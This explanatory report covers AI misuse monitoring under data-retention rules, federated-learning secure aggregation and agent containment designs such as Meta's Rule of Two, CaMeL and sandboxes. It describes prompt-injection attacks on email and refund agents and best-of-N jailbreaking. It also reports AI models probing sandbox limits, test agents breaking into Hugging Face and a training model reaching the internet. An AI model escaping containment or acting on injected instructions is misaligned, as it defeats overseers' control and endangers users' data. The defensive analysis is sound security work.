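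Verification also takes time that a team under attack doesn't have. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems over one weekend, so defenders would need approval before an incident begins. Hugging Face advises them instead to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, which avoids both the filter and the identity check. However, an attacker can download the same model.

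## Detecting misuse in data the provider may not read

Identity checks show who opened an account, but not whether a thief has stolen the password or an employee is misusing the account. Providers therefore also look for suspicious patterns in how approved customers use a model. Unlike filtering requests as they arrive, finding these patterns requires keeping and comparing past conversations, even if they contain a bank's trading plans or a hospital's patient records.

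### Why providers want to link conversations

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this attack as a reason for keeping records. Suppose that each variation has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

A filter that examines each failed attempt separately is unlikely to detect a campaign, but 300 near-identical attempts from one account are hard to mistake for normal use.

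Sometimes no single request is suspicious. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* mentions requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Someone who steals a company's credentials can likewise send requests that resemble the company's own, and only a change in behaviour over time reveals the theft. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

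Once a provider stores conversations, hackers can steal them, courts can order the provider to hand them over, and its staff may be able to read them. The amount at risk grows with the retention period. If a company has 10,000 conversations a day with a model, a thief could take 300,000 from a 30-day store but only 70,000 from a seven-day one. But a shorter period also makes it easier to avoid detection. With the seven-day store, an attacker can keep the first and last steps of a campaign from being stored at the same time by spreading it over just over a week, rather than more than 30 days.

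Anthropic chose a retention period of 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that should be 30 days. Anthropic also hasn't said how much of the stored traffic its software examines together.

### Why somebody has to review the alerts

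Suppose that a provider's software scans a million conversations, ten of which are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. This produces about ten correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alert is correct is

9.9/(9.9 + 1,000) = 1%.

At ten minutes per alert, one person would need more than four working weeks to check them all.

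A second automated check with the same accuracy would leave only one false alert, provided it didn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. A reviewer can do better with different evidence, such as what the account did last week or whether the user has a contract to test the system they seem to be attacking. Under zero data retention, the provider can't look up the account's history, and it probably never had a record of the contract, so the customer may be better placed to judge the alert.

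### From 30-day retention to customer-held records

Many regulated companies used AI models under zero data retention. Under this arrangement, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it can keep the conversations themselves when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, and began requiring 30 days of storage on every platform that offered them. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag. Anthropic says that it logs every such access and that reviewers cannot alter the log. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The change didn't affect consumer accounts because Anthropic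 already kept their conversations.

The rule also affected customers who used Claude through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. In June, AWS told customers that to use Fable 5 on Bedrock, they had to turn on a setting that let Bedrock share their data with model providers. Three days after launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the models because of the American export controls. InfoQ (2026) advised that customers who had turned on the setting for a whole account still had to restore zero retention, even though the models that required the setting were gone.

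According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar policy.

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data retention. On August 19, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across conversations without letting its staff read them. Its announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), criticised retention requirements without naming Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies directly.

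Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), at the start of September. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security reports that these customers accepted the need for review but objected to Anthropic doing it. Their own staff were already cleared to see material such as privileged legal documents, and trusting Anthropic with the data as well meant notifying clients and rewriting contracts.

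Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. On Bedrock, the exemption runs until December 31, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For these customers, Anthropic therefore gave up the linked records it had called necessary for detecting sophisticated misuse. Its announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, does not estimate how much risk this added. Anthropic may have considered large, well-known customers unlikely to cause harm, or it may have feared losing them to OpenAI.

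EFS entered public beta on November 23. Two days later OpenAI announced that it had begun testing Private Inference, which should hide conversations even while its computers process them. Private Safety Processing began rolling out in September, but only a small group of companies had it by late November, according to iXBT's Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*. OpenAI also promised a technical white paper in September but does not appear to have published it.

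### Who can read what

The table compares the three monitoring arrangements as the companies describe them.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI in a version under development | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the encryption keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | The customer |
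| What scans the conversations | Automated classifiers | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs on some services |
| What the AI company learns from an alert | Approved staff can read the conversation | The category and severity of the alert | That there is an alert, and some metadata |
| Who reviews the conversation | Anthropic, or AWS on Bedrock | The customer | The customer |

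Under EFS, a conversation goes through these steps:

1. The model answers, and the system writes an encrypted record to the customer's cloud storage. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. Anthropic says that it promptly deletes its temporary copies.
2. Monitoring software periodically scans the stored records for patterns across conversations. Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models told Metz that it would do "occasional 15-minute scans".
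3. If the software finds a pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as information such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. It doesn't include their text.
4. The customer's security team reviews the conversations and reports back to Anthropic within seven days.

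Reports differ on how the security team does this. Abdullahi says the team reviews the flagged transcripts. But the Brazilian report *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (Exame, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation as saying that the customer's staff can't directly read the stored safety records. A customer might therefore have to find the conversations in its own application logs, which would mean keeping another copy of the sensitive data.

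Controlling the keys also protects the customer less than it might seem to, because the monitoring system has to decrypt the records before it can check them for signs of an attack. OpenAI's promise has the same limit. According to its announcement, OpenAI "personnel" have no copy of the keys and can't read the content, but automated systems can. A customer with its own keys can cut off access and may be able to log when somebody uses the keys, but it still has to trust the software that reads the text.

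On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment. This keeps conversations away from Anthropic but requires the customer to trust Amazon or Google. These companies often store the customer's other data already, so trusting them with conversations may add little risk for many customers.

EFS also doesn't cover files that a customer uploads for repeated use, the results of batch jobs, or the session data of agents that Anthropic hosts. A bank that promised its clients zero retention would have to check each feature its staff use. The omission of hosted agents also matters for misuse, because Anthropic cites long-running agents as one of its reasons for monitoring across sessions.

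A customer that previously kept no conversations must now store them for 30 days. EFS therefore gives weaker privacy than the original zero retention did, even though Anthropic offers it under the same name. A thief who breaks into the customer's cloud account can find records that would not have existed before, and a court can order the customer to produce them.

### When the customer is the attacker

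Sending alerts to the customer suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief using its credentials. If the customer itself is planning an attack, the alert only warns the attackers that they have been detected. An alert would also warn a dishonest employee who works on the team that receives it.

Anthropic's September announcement said flags go directly to the customer. By November, Metz was reporting that Anthropic would get an alert too, although it couldn't open the related data. The alert helps with a dishonest customer because Anthropic knows there is a case for the customer to explain. But Anthropic can't check whether a reply such as "this was an authorised test" is true.

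A provider can still act without reading the conversation. OpenAI says it can use the category and severity of an alert to decide whether to enforce its rules, and AWS can suspend a customer who doesn't answer its questions about suspected abuse. But at the error rates in the earlier example, suspending an account after every alert would be a mistake about 99 times out of 100. Waiting for several alerts from the same account would reduce the mistakes, but it would also give a real attacker more time.

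The customer has seven days to reply, but the intruder at Hugging Face needed only a weekend, so an attack could be over before the reply is due. Cross-session monitoring is therefore more useful for finding a campaign and stopping its next steps than for preventing the first step. Preventing the first step still depends on the real-time filters, which remain in place under EFS.

A thief who takes over a customer's cloud account may also be able to delete the records or intercept the alerts. Separate logins for the storage and the model would reduce this risk. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer deletes records early or withdraws the encryption key. A provider could refuse further requests until the scans work again.

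Some attacks also spread across customers. Suppose a criminal steals credentials from 20 companies and uses each company's account for one step of an attack. If all the conversations were stored in one place, the provider could look for the common pattern. If they were in 20 separate stores, the provider could compare only what leaves those stores, such as the metadata in alerts, and a single harmless-looking step may not trigger an alert at all. Anthropic says it wants to correlate data "across time and accounts", but doesn't say whether EFS can do this across different companies. If it can't, Anthropic would lose some of the detection it cited to justify central storage.

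### Correcting a false alert

A company can investigate an alert using records in its own systems, and it can choose to share relevant information with OpenAI when it appeals. An innocent customer might then have to disclose the conversation that the system was supposed to keep private. A law firm might not be allowed to disclose the conversation, even if doing so would clear the firm.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how the system would handle false positives. OpenAI's announcement sets no deadline for deciding appeals and doesn't specify whether customers keep access while they wait. A suspension could harm a hospital that depends on a model, even if OpenAI later reversed it.

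The customer also has to review the alerts, and neither company has published how many a typical customer should expect. Large banks already employ teams for similar work, but a small software company may have nobody with the time or expertise. If such a company approved every alert without reading it, the provider would receive answers on time but learn nothing from them.

As with filters, false alerts may mostly affect certain customers, such as firms that test other companies' defences, unless the monitoring system accounts for their verified access.

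### What metadata reveals

An alert that contains no conversation text can still reveal something about the customer. If a provider sees ten alerts about stolen credentials at one bank in a day, it has good reason to suspect a security breach, perhaps before the bank has told its regulator. Alerts about biological weapons from a vaccine company might reveal when it started a confidential project.

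How much an alert reveals to the provider depends on how detailed it is. With eight categories and four levels of severity, an alert can take only 32 values, far too few to reproduce a document. But the provider also knows which customer each alert came from and when, so the alerts together reveal more over time. The provider could reduce the leak by using broader categories or weekly totals, but it would then learn about a serious attack later.

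Providers have also begun to let customers check who reads their data. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that shows eligible customers when Anthropic's staff manually view covered content. The log doesn't record automated processing, including safety classifiers and abuse detection. Customers can therefore check whether an employee opened a conversation, but not how often software scanned it or what the software was looking for.

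### Exceptions in the law

American law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse and has people review them, even for customers with zero retention. AWS also reserves the right to store and review such material on Bedrock, and may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives these reports.

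These exceptions can expose innocent material when the classifier makes a mistake. For example, a hospital might send an image of a child's injury for medical reasons, and a false alarm could lead a stranger to review it. Companies therefore need to mention this exception if they promise patients or clients that nobody outside will see their data.

A court order to preserve records during a lawsuit could also require a provider to keep data longer than the 30 days it promised. If customers store the data themselves, the provider has less to hand over, but the customers' own legal duties don't change.

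### Private Inference and confidential computing

EFS and Private Safety Processing concern who can read stored conversations. The model itself still has to process readable text, and an employee or an intruder with enough control over the provider's computers might copy it at that point. Private Inference is meant to prevent this through confidential computing, in which isolated hardware keeps data hidden from the operator of the machine. A typical system works as follows:

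1. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory and encrypts it with a key that the machine's operator can't obtain.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. Engineers call this remote attestation.
4. If they match, the customer's computer sends the prompt in an encrypted form that only the isolated software can read.

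The same method could protect misuse monitoring. The scanner would run in isolated hardware, read the stored conversations there, and output only a category and a severity. The customer could then check technically that the approved scanner was running, instead of relying only on a contract. In the OpenAI talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that confidential computing and encryption can improve both safety and privacy, and rejects the assumption that safety requires broad visibility into user data.

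Remote attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is harmless. Someone has to inspect the code to confirm that it doesn't, for example, hide part of a conversation in the alert. Publishing the code would let every customer inspect it, but would also help attackers find ways around the scanner. The provider could instead give the code to an independent auditor, who would have to repeat the inspection after each update.

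The hardware can also have security flaws. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's SGX, an earlier technology for isolated computing. Customers therefore have to trust the chip's manufacturer and install its security updates, although they no longer have to trust every employee of the AI provider.

OpenAI has not yet shown how Private Inference handles these problems. When the test began, it had not disclosed the technical implementation, the customers involved, the launch date or the price, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. The company says it is acquiring more confidential-computing capacity to expand the service.

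No independent evaluation of EFS, Private Safety Processing or Private Inference appears to be public. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried EFS before the beta, but Anthropic has not published detection or false-alarm rates from those trials. Its announcement quotes customers who praise the privacy arrangements, which suggests that large companies can accept them but does not show that the monitoring catches attackers. To test this, evaluators could plant attacks spread over several sessions and companies among ordinary work, then compare how many attacks the provider caught and how many false alerts it raised with central storage and with EFS.

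### Hidden data in federated learning

Researchers faced a simpler version of this problem several years earlier in federated learning, in which devices such as phones, called clients, help train a shared model. Each client sends the server an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's weights. An update can reveal facts about the client's data, so *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), by Bonawitz and colleagues at Google, introduced a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

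Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 1, 2 and 30. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. A and B choose 17, A and C choose 8, and B and C choose 5.

| Client | Value | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 + 17 + 8 = 26 |
| B | 2 | 2 − 17 + 5 = −10 |
| C | 30 | 30 − 8 − 5 = 17 |
| Total | 33 | 33 |

When the server adds the three messages, the masks cancel and it gets the correct total. Real systems use much larger masks and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so each message looks like a random number.

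If honest values are never above 5, C's value of 30 is clearly wrong, but the server sees only the total, 33. It can tell that at least one client broke the limit, because three honest clients could send at most 15. It can't tell which, since A or B could equally have sent the 30. With 1,000 clients, the total might normally be about 1,500, and an extra 30 would not look unusual.

Cryptography can enforce the limit without revealing the values. A client with value x first sends a commitment,

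c = gˣ × hʳ,

where g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group and r is a secret random number. The commitment hides x but prevents the client from changing it later. Multiplying all three commitments gives a commitment to 33, which the server can use to check the total.

The client then proves that both x and 5 − x can be written with three binary digits, so both lie between 0 and 7. For B's value of 2, the digits are 010 and 011. The proof shows that every digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. C can't produce a valid proof because 30 needs five digits and 5 − 30 is negative, so the server rejects its value.

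After the server rejects C, the messages from A and B add up to 16 instead of 3, because the masks they shared with C no longer cancel. The server has to recover those two masks, 8 and 5, and subtract them. If C's message had no other mask, the server could then unmask it too and learn the 30. The 2017 protocol prevents this by giving each client an additional private mask.

Three research systems add checks of this kind to secure aggregation. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) can limit both the individual numbers in an update and its overall length. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) enforces similar limits while greatly reducing the data clients have to send. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) can apply much more general rules. It splits each update into pieces that mean nothing on their own and shares them among the other clients, who help check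 the update without learning it.

None of these proofs can show that a value within the limit is honest. A client whose true value is 1 can send 5 and pass the check. If 100 of 1,000 clients do this while the others average 1.5, the overall average rises to 1.85. The RoFL paper found that limits on size prevented some severe attacks, but that attacks on rare inputs were harder to stop because a model also has to learn from unusual honest data. A strict limit can therefore exclude legitimate minorities, as deleting outliers from training data can. If C were a hospital reporting 30 real cases during an outbreak, the server would discard the most important number because it exceeded the limit.

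"At most 5" is also a much more precise rule than "not planning a cyberattack". A provider could use cryptography or confidential computing to prove that an approved classifier gave a hidden conversation a low score, but the proof would not reduce the classifier's false alerts.

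## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

Filters and misuse monitoring have to tell harmful behaviour from harmless, and they make mistakes. A limit on access doesn't depend on that judgement. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whatever led it to try.

### One limit against four causes

Suppose that an online shop's support agent can issue refunds. Four things could make it pay out money that the shop doesn't owe:

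- A customer's message contains a prompt injection.
- A thief has taken over an employee's account and gives the agent orders.
- The agent misreads $40.00 as $4,000.
- Training rewarded the model for satisfied customers, so it refunds anyone who complains.

If these causes have probabilities p₁ to p₄ in a given month, and the agent could pay out up to D before anyone noticed, the expected loss is at most

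(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) × D.

With invented probabilities of 1%, 0.5%, 2% and 0.1%, and a D of $10,000, this comes to $360 a month. A perfect defence against prompt injection would lower it to $260. A cap of $500 on the month's refunds would lower it to $18, and the shop wouldn't need to know which cause was most likely. But with the cap, a customer who is due $600 must wait for a member of staff, and small refunds can still go to the wrong people.

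The cap works only if software outside the model enforces it. An instruction such as "never refund more than $500" relies on a model that an attacker may have hijacked. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a commentary by a security specialist, argues that a model's judgment that an action would help with its task should never count as permission to take it.

Limiting what an agent can reach and do matters more with newer models. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but a newer one often kept looking for ways to act outside it. The company now requires the limits to withstand "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach" them, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*.

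### The parts of a limit

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle for computer systems in 1975. An agent that schedules meetings, for example, needs to read a calendar and add entries to it, but developers often find it easier to give the agent access to the user's whole account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there. A company therefore has to check each action as well as the login.

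A sandbox usually combines file isolation and network isolation. The operating system lets the agent and any program it starts open only certain folders. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a separate program that passes on requests to approved addresses and refuses the rest. Each depends on the other, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file may be able to rewrite the settings that restrict its network access.

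A list of approved addresses can also be too broad. If a company allows a site where anyone can upload files, an agent could send confidential data to a stranger's account there. Another weakness arises when programs outside the sandbox act on the agent's output without checking it. The SC Media commentator's research team presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools, all of which involved this weakness. The boundary therefore has to cover every system that acts on the agent's output.

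Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. A standing credential works until somebody cancels it. If that happens after a year, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for six months on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a token that expires after 15 minutes. Short lifetimes protect less against misuse by the agent itself, because software can do a lot of damage in 15 minutes, so a token should also cover only one task.

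Developers can also keep credentials out of the agent's files. In IT Brew's *New partnership between 1Password and OpenAI provides access tools, privacy*, the password company 1Password says its own product supplies credentials to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, through a temporary file in memory, so that nothing remains on disk.

The system can pause and ask a person before taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. The approval screen should show details taken directly from the action, such as the recipient's address and the full text of a message. If the model writes the description, a hijacked model can describe a theft as a routine backup.

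These parts can partly replace one another. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft had to choose between two options for an agent that helps run its Azure cloud service: human review, which made the agent safer but less autonomous, and standing credentials, which kept it autonomous but increased the risk. Microsoft compromised by enforcing the limits in the software that surrounds the model.

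### An email assistant with one ability removed

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that reads new mail from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam message with hidden instructions to collect private messages and forward them. The attack needs all three abilities, so removing any one stops it.

| Ability removed | How | What the user loses |
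|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted mail | The assistant processes mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from strangers |
| Seeing private data | The assistant works without the user's inbox or other sensitive systems | Answers that draw on past messages |
| Sending freely | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Replies while the user is away |

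The three designs stop the same attack but differ in what else they prevent. An assistant that reads only trusted mail can still forward a private message to the wrong person by mistake, because it can both read the inbox and send mail. An attacker may also take over a trusted friend's account. The list of trusted senders can also be unfair. A recruiter's assistant that reads mail only from existing contacts would ignore applicants who don't know anybody at the company.

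An assistant that can't see the inbox can't leak it, whether through a prompt injection, a thief, a mistake or the model's own misbehaviour. Blocking access to the inbox gives the broadest privacy protection but removes most of the reason for having an email assistant. Some security risk remains if the assistant can send from the user's real address, because an attacker who hijacks it could send fraudulent messages to other people.

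An email assistant that needs the user's approval to send messages can still read all the mail and draft replies. This limit prevents the assistant from sending private mail to outsiders because of an injection, a mistake or misbehaviour, as long as it covers every outgoing route. Opening a web page can also leak data if the agent writes the address itself, because the address can contain a stolen message. The limit doesn't stop a thief who has taken over the user's account, because the thief can ask the assistant to read the mail aloud and can approve the drafts. An injected instruction could also cause the assistant to write a false summary, which Meta counts as a less serious consequence.

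Most people would probably give up the least by approving drafts. A company that answers thousands of routine enquiries might instead remove the private data and let the assistant reply from public information.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule generalises the example. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

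- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta based the rule on a similar one for the Chromium browser and on the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

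Under Meta's rule, a travel assistant may search the web and see the customer's personal details, but a person confirms every booking. A research assistant may visit any site and fill in forms, but its browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins. A coding agent may change a company's live systems, but filters block material from unknown authors, and people correct the filters' mistakes.

An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. For example, it could research a problem on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch must go only one way, because the model's context may still contain a hidden instruction from a web page.

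The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it treats its three properties as yes-or-no when they are matters of degree. An agent that can see one customer's address and one that can see a million medical records both have property B. Meta also warns that the rule does not address an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it gives no measurements of how many attacks the rule stops or how many tasks the rule prevents.

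### Six design patterns

The Rule of Two either removes a whole ability from the agent or adds a person to supervise it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) proposes designs meant to keep more of the agent's abilities while limiting how untrusted text can affect its actions. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

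| Pattern | How it works | What an email assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Open the unread mail when asked |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Read today's mail, then send a summary to an address the user gave |
| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Find every message that contains an invoice |
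| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but sees no untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Save a summary that the planning model never reads |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and the program handles the untrusted data | Match invoices to orders and file them |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes untrusted text once it has served its purpose | Turn a stranger's question into a search, then answer without the original wording |

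Most of the patterns still let an attacker influence something. In the plan-then-execute pattern, a malicious message can't add a recipient, but it can change the content of the summary. In the map-reduce pattern, a fake invoice can turn a "no" into a "yes", but it can't affect how the system classifies other messages.

An ordinary agent can change its plan after reading a result, but most of these designs prevent that when the result is untrusted, which makes the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees if they must handle any task. They recommend building agents for particular applications, where a developer can predict which actions the agent will need.

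### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, develops the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a user asks, "Send Ana the contract she mentioned in her last email." CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that finds Ana's last email, extracts the name of the contract, opens that file and sends it to her.
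2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the email and returns the file's name. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each action, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. If the action breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

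An attacker might forge an email from Ana that names the company's salary file instead of a contract. The email can't add new steps to the fixed program, but the program would still fetch the wrong file. The labels prevent the leak because they record that only the personnel department may read the salary file, and Ana doesn't work there. The older dual-model pattern controls which actions happen but has no equivalent check on the data they use.

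Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, with prompt injections hidden in the data. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

CaMeL offers a guarantee instead of a detection rate, but its protection depends on how good the policies are. A policy that lets everyone read the salary file would let the attack succeed. The labels also don't show whether a summary is true, so a dishonest email can still mislead the user. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, that frequent questions can tire users, and that a program's visible behaviour can leak information indirectly.

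A later critique, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), focuses on CaMeL's assumption that the user's request is safe. If a user pastes in text that contains an injection, the privileged model treats it as an instruction. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests first and auditing outputs afterwards, which brings back filters and their false alarms. Because of the same assumption, CaMeL does little to stop someone using a stolen account, except where a policy forbids the action for everyone.

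Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally decide where to click after seeing untrusted content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the trusted model write a plan with many branches in advance. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, agents using this method kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, a much larger drop than CaMeL had on AgentDojo. An attacker who controls what appears on the screen can still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

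*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) proposes a less rigid design called Fides. It also labels data, but the agent can read results and change its plan. Once untrusted text has reached the planning model, the policy can block consequential tools. This resembles Meta's one-way switch, except that software, rather than the developer, determines when the switch happens.

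### Lockdown Mode and Claude Code

OpenAI applied a simpler limit to ChatGPT in February 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, describes Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security staff. It became available to organisations first. In this mode, ChatGPT's browser shows only stored copies of web pages, so a hijacked conversation can't send private data to an attacker's site through a live request. Some features are turned off entirely, and administrators choose which connected apps remain available and which actions are allowed within them.

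Lockdown Mode mostly restricts property C of Meta's rule. A stored page can still contain a prompt injection that distorts an answer. The user also loses current information, which matters little for a historical question but could make the browser useless for checking whether a flight is late.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before changing files or running most commands. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox, which it described in *Beyond permission prompts*. By default, commands in the sandbox can change files only in the project's folder and can connect only to approved addresses, through a proxy. The agent works without asking within those limits and asks the user if it needs to go beyond them.

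Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. The report doesn't compare the number of harmful actions before and after the change, so the figure only shows that users were interrupted less often. Fewer requests would make users safer only if the sandbox contains the actions they no longer review, or if they read the remaining requests more carefully.

### Approval fatigue

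People probably read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. Someone with ten minutes a day has six seconds for each of 100 requests, but more than half a minute for each of 16. Most requests are harmless, so people also learn to expect no bad consequences from clicking "approve".

Hospitals had the same problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. A high override rate was partly reasonable because many of the alerts were unimportant, but it also made the important ones easier to miss.

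Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Users could review requests carefully and still approve that many, because well over 93% of the requests may be safe. A better test of their care would be to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and measure how many people approve the harmful ones as the number of requests per day varies.

Extra approvals can conflict with those already in place. If a company adds a confirmation for every file the agent opens, it may weaken the confirmation for payments. The company can avoid this by requiring approval only for actions with serious consequences and using a sandbox to contain the rest.

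Companies have also begun to replace some human approvals with automated ones. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which a classifier decides whether Claude Code may take an action. Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. OpenAI uses automatic review alongside sandboxes for its long-running agents, and Meta is researching agents that supervise other agents. Automated review avoids the problem of human fatigue, but it depends on correctly identifying harmful actions, so it has the same weaknesses as a filter.

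### OpenAI's offline training environment

The most ambitious published example of isolation is for training models that may be better at hacking than most of the people guarding them. OpenAI began strengthening its research systems after its test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes stronger sandboxes for code that models write, fewer standing privileges, and network controls that should still work if an attacker compromises one part.

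On September 20, a model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured service, and OpenAI paused its frontier training until October 1. The company publicly described the new environment on October 23, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces its statement.

The design centres on what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large collection of stored and indexed web pages in which models can practise searching, browsing and using applications without accessing live sites. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but can communicate only with authorised agents.

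Several barriers surround this world:

- Sandboxes restrict what each agent's programs may do.
- Virtual machines, which are simulated computers, separate those programs from the physical machine.
- Identity checks and traffic filters control which services can talk to one another.
- An outer network boundary cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the public internet.
- Monitoring systems can stop a run when they detect dangerous activity.

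According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it is less certain then that a model will behave as intended. Once the model has passed its safety reviews and people use it for ordinary work, the company has to rely more on the model's own training and other controls.

OpenAI had teams of its most capable models attack the barriers, and repaired the faults they found. The company reported that the models found no easily exploited way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* notes that outside evaluators had not verified all the repairs.

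### What isolation makes harder

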